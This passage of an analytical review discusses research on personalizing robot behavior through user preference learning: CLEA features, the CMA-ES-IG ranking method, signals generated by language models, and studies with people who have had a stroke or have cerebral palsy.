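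For head movements, however, the untrained network tied with CLEA for the best result, and no method differed significantly from any other after correction for the number of comparisons. A model that learned directly from the raw head movements, without separate features, was right only 57% of the time. These results suggest that a short, fixed description of each movement helps a great deal, but they give no evidence that the description has to come from browsing. The students also chose which movements to try by looking at graphs of the robot's joint angles, which may be hard for a novice to read. If so, the movements they tried and ignored would reveal little about which movements they liked.

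The very high accuracies also warrant some caution because the researchers don't say whether they kept each ranking whole when they divided the data. If they split a ranking's pairs between training and test sets, a network that had learned that someone prefers A to B and B to C could predict that they prefer A to C, even with meaningless features.

A second test used the simple weighted sum, R = ω · Φ, with 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 features for each of the three types of behavior. The alignment score in this test is the cosine similarity between a person's estimated weights and the features of the person's favorite behavior, averaged over 100 pairwise comparisons. A CLEA-based method had the highest score in 13 of the 15 cases. The table gives the scores with 8 features, except those of the untrained network, which scored about 0 on all three types.

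| Features from | Videos | Sounds | Head movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | .127 | .267 | .051 |
| Autoencoder | .024 | .038 | .014 |
| Variational autoencoder | .269 | .234 | .207 |
| CLEA alone | .012 | .058 | .284 |
| CLEA + autoencoder | .315 | .260 | .079 |
| CLEA + variational autoencoder | .196 | .438 | .009 |

The count of 13 out of 15 somewhat overstates CLEA's advantage, because three of the seven methods used it. If all seven were equally good, one of those three would still win six or seven times. CLEA alone won only once. A fairer comparison is between the same method with and without browsing data. Adding CLEA improved the variational autoencoder's score in 11 of the 15 cases and the plain autoencoder's in 9, but it lowered the plain autoencoder's score in four of the five head-movement cases. Dennler and colleagues explain that gestures of fear and excitement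 use very similar joint positions, so an autoencoder puts them close together while CLEA tries to separate them. So browsing data usually help, but a designer would have to test which combination suits a given kind of behavior.

The researchers also looked at which pictures each network represented as similar. For a map that someone had chosen for "searching", CLEA-based features gave other map-like images, while the autoencoders gave images with a similar square layout. For "has item", CLEA-based features gave containers. These are selected examples, but they illustrate what the method is meant to do.

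### The favorite as the "true" preference

The best alignment score was only .438, where 1 would be a perfect match. The score is low partly because it averages over all 100 comparisons, including the early ones, when the model has little data about the person. It may also be low because the researchers couldn't observe a person's true weights, so they used the features of the behavior that the person ranked highest as the right answer.

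A favorite's features can differ a lot from the weights that made it the favorite. User A in the earlier example, with weights (2, −1), dislikes noise but usually picks the loud bark, with features (1, 1), over the chime. The researchers' method would record A's true preference as (1, 1), which would mean A likes noise. A model that had learned A's weights perfectly would score only .32. The score therefore can't prove whether a model has learned why a person likes something. Participants also chose their favorite from only the roughly 40 behaviors they saw, and they might have preferred another from the full library.

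Testing the model on choices it was not trained on avoids this problem, but CLEA showed no advantage in that test for head movements. A more direct check would be to have the model pick a new behavior for each person and then ask them whether they prefer it to their current favorite.

Dennler and colleagues raise a different concern about homes where people already know their robot. Someone who has found signals they like has little reason to keep browsing, so new data could stop coming in. This matters less if features learned from new owners also work for long-standing ones. The test with 42 new people is encouraging on that point, but like the first 25, they were mostly young students from the same university, and they worked with signals for the same robot. Older people or people with disabilities may care about features that these students never explored, such as whether a sound is audible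 through a hearing aid.

### Signals from language models

RoSiD's users can choose signals only from its library. Language models could remove this limit by creating signals on request. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, describes robots driven by such models as able to generate new social signals, whereas older systems followed scripts.

In *SiSCo*, an early system by Sonawani, Weigend and Ben Amor (2024), GPT-4-Turbo helps when a robot arm gets stuck while assembling a structure. It writes the code for a picture that shows a human partner which object to place and where. In a study with 21 people, participants completed the step in an average of 11 seconds when the picture was projected onto the table, compared with 43 seconds with written instructions. The success rate was 97% with the picture and 82% with the instructions. Because the language model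 produced both, the study shows the advantage of pictures over text for this task. It did not compare generated signals with ones that users design.

Expressive movement has proved harder. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lee, Salim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write gestures for the humanoid robot Pepper to accompany 50 spoken phrases. The first gestures often looked stiff. In each of five rounds, 50 new people rated videos of the gestures. After each of the first four rounds, the researchers used the averaged ratings and a summary of the comments to improve the model. Ratings rose significantly for every category of phrase. For example, the relevance rating for encouragement gestures rose from 2.00 to 2.78 out of 5. But by the fifth round the gestures had become less varied, and without the earlier feedback in its prompt,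 the retrained model used the same four or five for everything. Using averaged ratings also steers the model toward gestures that suit a typical viewer rather than any one person.

Hielscher, Scaparro and Arras (2026), in *Context-Aware Generation and Modulation of Expressive Motion Behavior using Multimodal Foundation Models*, avoided some of the stiffness by having a model choose from more than 30 recorded gestures and adjust their style, such as speed and exaggeration, to a described situation. The 30 people who completed the study (of 38 recruited) rated the adjusted gestures as a better fit to the situation than the same system's unadjusted ones. Participants didn't all agree on what fits, and some commented that they expected a robot to function normally even when it was very low on energy, as it was in one scenario.

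The system could resolve such a disagreement only by learning what its own user wants, which none of these three systems does. A system could use a language model to propose several new signals from a user's description, then learn from the user's choices among them. CLEA's features could help with learning from those choices, because its network can describe a new video or sound as easily as one from the library. No study appears to have tried this combination.

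## Ranking robot behaviors: simulations, a laboratory trial and studies with patients

In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler and colleagues learn each user's weights from rankings. The user watches a few behaviors, ranks them, and then gets a new set. The paper introduces a way of choosing each set so that users find the behaviors easy to rank and see them improve.

### What a robot learns from a ranking

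The researchers treat a ranking as a series of choices. The user picks a favorite from the set, then a favorite from the rest, and so on. The probability of picking behavior i is

P(i) = e^Rᵢ / (sum of e^R over all behaviors still in the set)

With two behaviors left, this is the Bradley-Terry rule. In a constructed example, three behaviors have rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. The user picks the best one first with probability 0.63 and then the second best with probability 0.62, so the whole ranking is correct only 39% of the time.

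The robot keeps a range of possible weights, each with its own probability. After every ranking, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the weights that best explain the user's order. It doesn't rule out any weights after a single ranking, because rankings can be wrong.

### Two older ways to choose the options

One existing method, information gain, chooses the set whose ranking should reveal the most about the user's weights. It scores each possible set as

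(the robot's uncertainty about the ranking) − (the user's own uncertainty, averaged over the possible weights)

The method looks for behaviors that the user can rank but the robot can't. The robot is most uncertain about the ranking when its current estimate gives every option the same reward, and the user is least uncertain when the options are far apart in the feature space.

This becomes a problem as the robot's estimate improves. All possible behaviors can be represented as points in a ball of radius 1, where higher points have higher estimated rewards. Options with equal estimated rewards then lie on a horizontal slice of the ball. A slice at height 0.9 is only 0.87 wide, while the slice through the middle is 2 wide. To keep the options far apart, the method picks them from the middle, where the estimated reward is about 0. Once the estimate is accurate, the user also finds these options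 mediocre and can't tell from them that the robot has learned what they like.

The other method is CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), a general search technique that engineers have also used to adjust exoskeletons so that walking takes less energy. It draws options at random from a bell-shaped cloud of points around its best estimate. After each ranking, it moves the center of the cloud toward the options the user ranked highly and stretches the cloud in promising directions. The options improve over time, but most points lie near the cloud's center, so the user often has to rank behaviors that look almost the same.

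Under the choice rule, if two options have rewards of .92 and .90, the user picks the better one only 50.5% of the time, close to a coin toss. With rewards of .90 and .40, theTFigure is 62%. CMA-ES treats both answers as equally reliable, so a near-random answer can move the cloud in the wrong direction.

### How CMA-ES-IG works

CMA-ES-IG (CMA-ES with information gain) keeps the moving cloud but spreads out the options. Each round has five steps:

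1. It draws many points from the current cloud.
2. It sorts them into clusters of nearby points, with one cluster for each option the user will see.
3. It shows the user the behaviors at the cluster centers. If the robot has only a fixed set of recorded behaviors, it shows the recording closest to each center.
4. The user ranks the behaviors.
5. It updates the probabilities of the user's possible weights, and moves and reshapes the cloud as CMA-ES does.

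With one feature, the cloud might yield points at −1.1, −0.9, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.1. Three points drawn at random could be −0.1, 0 and 0.1, which a user could hardly tell apart. Clustering gives −1, 0 and 1 instead.

Despite its name, the 2026 version of CMA-ES-IG doesn't calculate information gain. It chooses options that are far apart, an idea taken from information gain, but doesn't search for options that the robot can't rank, which makes it fast. With 32 features, it chose a set in about 5 milliseconds. Choosing one by information gain took more than 6 seconds, long enough to annoy someone waiting for the next set.

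Even with clustering, the last few sets may be hard to rank, because the cluster centers move closer together as the cloud shrinks around a good guess. Clustering also relies on distances between features, which matter to the user only if they match differences that people notice. Good features, which CLEA is meant to provide, are therefore as important as the choice of options.

### Simulations with 100 users

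Dennler and colleagues tested the three methods on 100 simulated users, who each ranked four behaviors at a time for 30 rounds. The alignment score here is the cosine similarity between the estimated weights and the simulated user's true weights. Quality is the average reward of the behaviors offered. Both measures are averages over the 30 rounds, so they favor methods that do well early.

| Number of features | Measure | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
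|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Alignment | .882 | .908 | .928 |
| 8 | Alignment | .810 | .847 | .849 |
| 16 | Alignment | .718 | .692 | .606 |
| 32 | Alignment | .517 | .457 | .374 |
| 4 | Quality | .82 | .74 | .00 |
| 8 | Quality | .73 | .69 | .00 |
| 16 | Quality | .67 | .60 | .00 |
| 32 | Quality | .53 | .45 | .00 |

With 4 or 8 features, information gain learns preferences best and CMA-ES-IG worst. With 16 or 32, the order is reversed. CMA-ES-IG shows better options in every case. The zeros for information gain reflect where it searches for options rather than poor learning, since it learns the user's weights very well with few features.

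All these simulated users followed the choice rule the robot assumed, and their preferences were exact weighted sums of the features. The simulations therefore compare the methods only when the model of the user is correct, and they can't test how well that model describes people.

The researchers then simulated four robot tasks with four features each: landing a spacecraft, driving on a highway, designing a robot's face and choosing its voice. CMA-ES-IG again showed better options than the other two methods. The researchers concluded that its accuracy was no more than .03 below that of either of the others on all four tasks.

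The main results contradict this claim for voice design, where CMA-ES-IG trails information gain by .051 in alignment (.801 against .852) and by .065 in regret, the reward a user loses by getting the robot's best guess instead of the best behavior available. The appendix reports gaps of only about .015 and .014 for the same task, which would support the claim. At least one set of figures must be wrong. The project's code is public, so another group could rerun the simulation. The other three tasks fit the claim in both the main results and the appendix.

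### A trial with 14 students

Fourteen people then used the methods on two real robots. They taught a JACO robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, gestures for happiness, sadness and anger. With each robot they tried all three methods, one per object or emotion, in random order. They ranked three behaviors at a time. They could also save a favorite for reference and press a button to see the behavior the robot predicted they would like best.

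After each method, participants rated how much the robot had adapted to them and how easy it was to teach. After each robot, they ranked the three methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best).

| Average | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived adaptation | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Ease of use | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Rank | 1.48 | .89 | .63 |

The ratings are probably on a scale from 0 to 8, though the appendix gives it as 1 to 7. CMA-ES-IG scored significantly higher than both other methods for adaptation, but significantly higher than only CMA-ES for ease of use. The ease-of-use result fits the theory, because information gain also offers options that are far apart.

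The ratings differ by only about half a point, while the ranks differ much more. A forced ranking can exaggerate small differences, since even someone who barely notices one has to put a method first. But participants were very consistent. The test statistic for CMA-ES-IG against information gain was 0, which means that no participant ranked information gain higher when the researchers combined the results for the two robots.

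The trial measured how participants felt about teaching the robot, but not whether it ended up with the right behavior. The arm had four features and Blossom had six, and in the first simulations information gain tended to learn more accurately in that range. Participants may therefore have preferred a method that learned slightly less about them. The researchers could have checked this by showing each person the final behavior from each method, without labels, and asking which one they liked best.

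The adaptation questions also favor a method whose learning users can see. One question is whether the robot has become more competent over time, and users of information gain see little sign of this unless they press the button for the predicted best behavior. If the robot showed that behavior automatically after every ranking, information gain might seem just as adaptive. Testing this would separate the benefit of better options from the benefit of seeing progress.

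*Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a trial with 14 people. The ethics approval number, ages, genders, average ratings and test statistics all match, so this is the same trial. In the 2024 version of CMA-ES-IG, the robot showed a representative sample from each part of the cloud instead of the cluster centers. Participants probably used that version, though the two versions should produce similar options.

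The participants were a convenience sample of university students aged 19 to 32. The researchers acknowledge that these students may not represent the people who would use an assistive robot, and recommend further trials with people who have motor impairments.

### Studies with people who have cerebral palsy or have had a stroke

The group has worked with patients in other studies, but in the three described here, no patients used a robot that had learned their preferences.

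Dennler, Yunis and colleagues (2021), in *Personalizing User Engagement Dynamics in a Non-Verbal Communication Game for Cerebral Palsy*, invited ten people aged 9 to 22 to play a guessing game, first with a robot and then with a screen that had the same face and voice. Each player thought of a number and answered guesses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while a powered brace supported the gesture. The players rated the robot higher for companionship and enjoyment, but were no more engaged with it than with the screen.

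When the participants could choose what to do next, one picked the robot, five picked the screen and four stopped. The researchers suggest that some were tired or didn't want to make the experimenter swap the equipment. Everyone had also played with the robot first, so its ratings could be higher partly because the players were less tired.

To personalize the robot's feedback, the researchers estimated how likely each player was to become engaged after encouragement or after praise for an especially good gesture. Encouragement worked better for seven players and praise for three. In a simulation based on these data, a robot that chose feedback to suit the player's type kept players engaged longer than one that chose at random, but a robot that assumed the wrong type did worse than random. Early in teaching, when a robot has little data about its user, varying its behavior may therefore be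 safer than guessing the user's type. No participant received the personalized feedback, and the simulation probably overstates its benefit because the simulated players came from the same data as the types.

Two later studies involved people who had had a stroke. Dennler, Cain and colleagues (2023), in *A Metric for Characterizing the Arm Nonuse Workspace in Post-stroke Individuals*, measured how much people neglect an arm they can still use. A robot arm held a button at 100 points in front of the person, and a socially assistive robot gave instructions. The person reached for the button first with either arm and then only with the affected one. The analysis compared 14 stroke survivors, who came for up to three sessions, with ten adults who had not had a stroke.

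The new score had a correlation of .693 with an established clinical test and a reliability of .908 across sessions. Scores from the first session differed more from those of the other two sessions than those two differed from each other, so the researchers recommend a short practice session. A robot that learns preferences might need one too, since people's first reactions to it may not last.

This study measured individual differences but deliberately personalized nothing, because a standard test has to be the same for everyone. However, six of the 12 participants interviewed talked about adapting the difficulty of the task. Others wanted to choose music or decorate the robot with stickers, and one wanted it to comment on how fast they reached.

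Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Personalized Difficulty of Rehabilitation Exercises Using Causal Trees*, studied difficulty using reaching times from 15 stroke survivors and ten adults without a stroke. Most of the participants were probably also in the 2023 study, since the procedure is the same and the demographic figures largely match. For each target, the researchers defined difficulty as the stroke survivor's reaching time minus the comparison group's average. Some people found it harder to reach up, others to reach far.

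Their method divides the space in front of a person into regions of similar difficulty. It explained 82.6% of the variation in difficulty, only slightly more than the next best model's 81.2%. Its larger advantage may be that a therapist can read the result as a map or as a tree of simple rules, such as whether a target is above a certain height. The 82.6% figure comes from 100 trees combined, though, and a single readable tree may be less accurate.

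Here the researchers personalized the estimate of difficulty but didn't use it to adjust anyone's exercises. The estimate also describes a patient's ability rather than their preference. A patient may prefer easy targets but recover better with harder ones, so a therapist would not want the robot to choose exercises based on the patient's rankings alone. The robot can record reaching times during the exercise, without having to ask the patient any questions.

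### The effort of giving feedback

Ranking behaviors takes time because the user has to watch each one. One handover by the JACO arm lasts nine seconds, so a participant in the 14-person trial, with five minutes per method, could watch and rank at most 11 sets of three. At that speed, a person would spend 18 minutes just watching the behaviors for the 30 rankings of four used in the simulations. Participants in the trial also had to drag boxes on a screen, which may be difficult for someone with limited use of their hands.

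In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) argue that repeated comparisons are too tiring for people with severe motor impairments. At the University of Pittsburgh, they showed ten adults with partial or complete paralysis videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal. The participants gave their preferences for its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them. Each person used a questionnaire, comparisons between pairs of settings, and free comments by speech or text.

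A full set of comparisons would have taken 153 answers. Participants gave about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. The comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds on average, and participants reported less mental and physical demand, effort and frustration than with the comparisons. The questionnaire took only 4 minutes 10 seconds. Shankar and colleagues still favor comments because researchers would have to write a new questionnaire for every new robot ability.

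Their system uses a language model to interpret each comment in light of the person's disability and a standard framework from occupational therapy. If someone says the robot feels unsafe on their left side, the model might infer that the robot should keep farther away on that side. The system then turns these inferences into yes-or-no rules for the robot, and a second language model checks that the rules are complete and unambiguous. Participants mostly agreed with the rules the system made for them, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what the participants had said.

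This is good evidence against asking people with paralysis to compare every pair of settings, but CMA-ES-IG doesn't do that. It chooses a few behaviors at a time and can stop whenever the user is satisfied. The Pittsburgh group argues that even methods with carefully selected questions require too much interaction, but it didn't test one. Its participants also didn't see a robot follow their finished rules, so the study doesn't establish whether comments lead to better behavior than comparisons.

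The better method may depend on what the user wants to change. Speed and distance have names, so a user can easily ask a robot to move more slowly or stay farther away. It is much harder to describe what is wrong with a robot's sad gesture than to point to a better one. A robot could use a spoken comment to choose where CMA-ES-IG starts its search, so the user might need to do only a few rankings.
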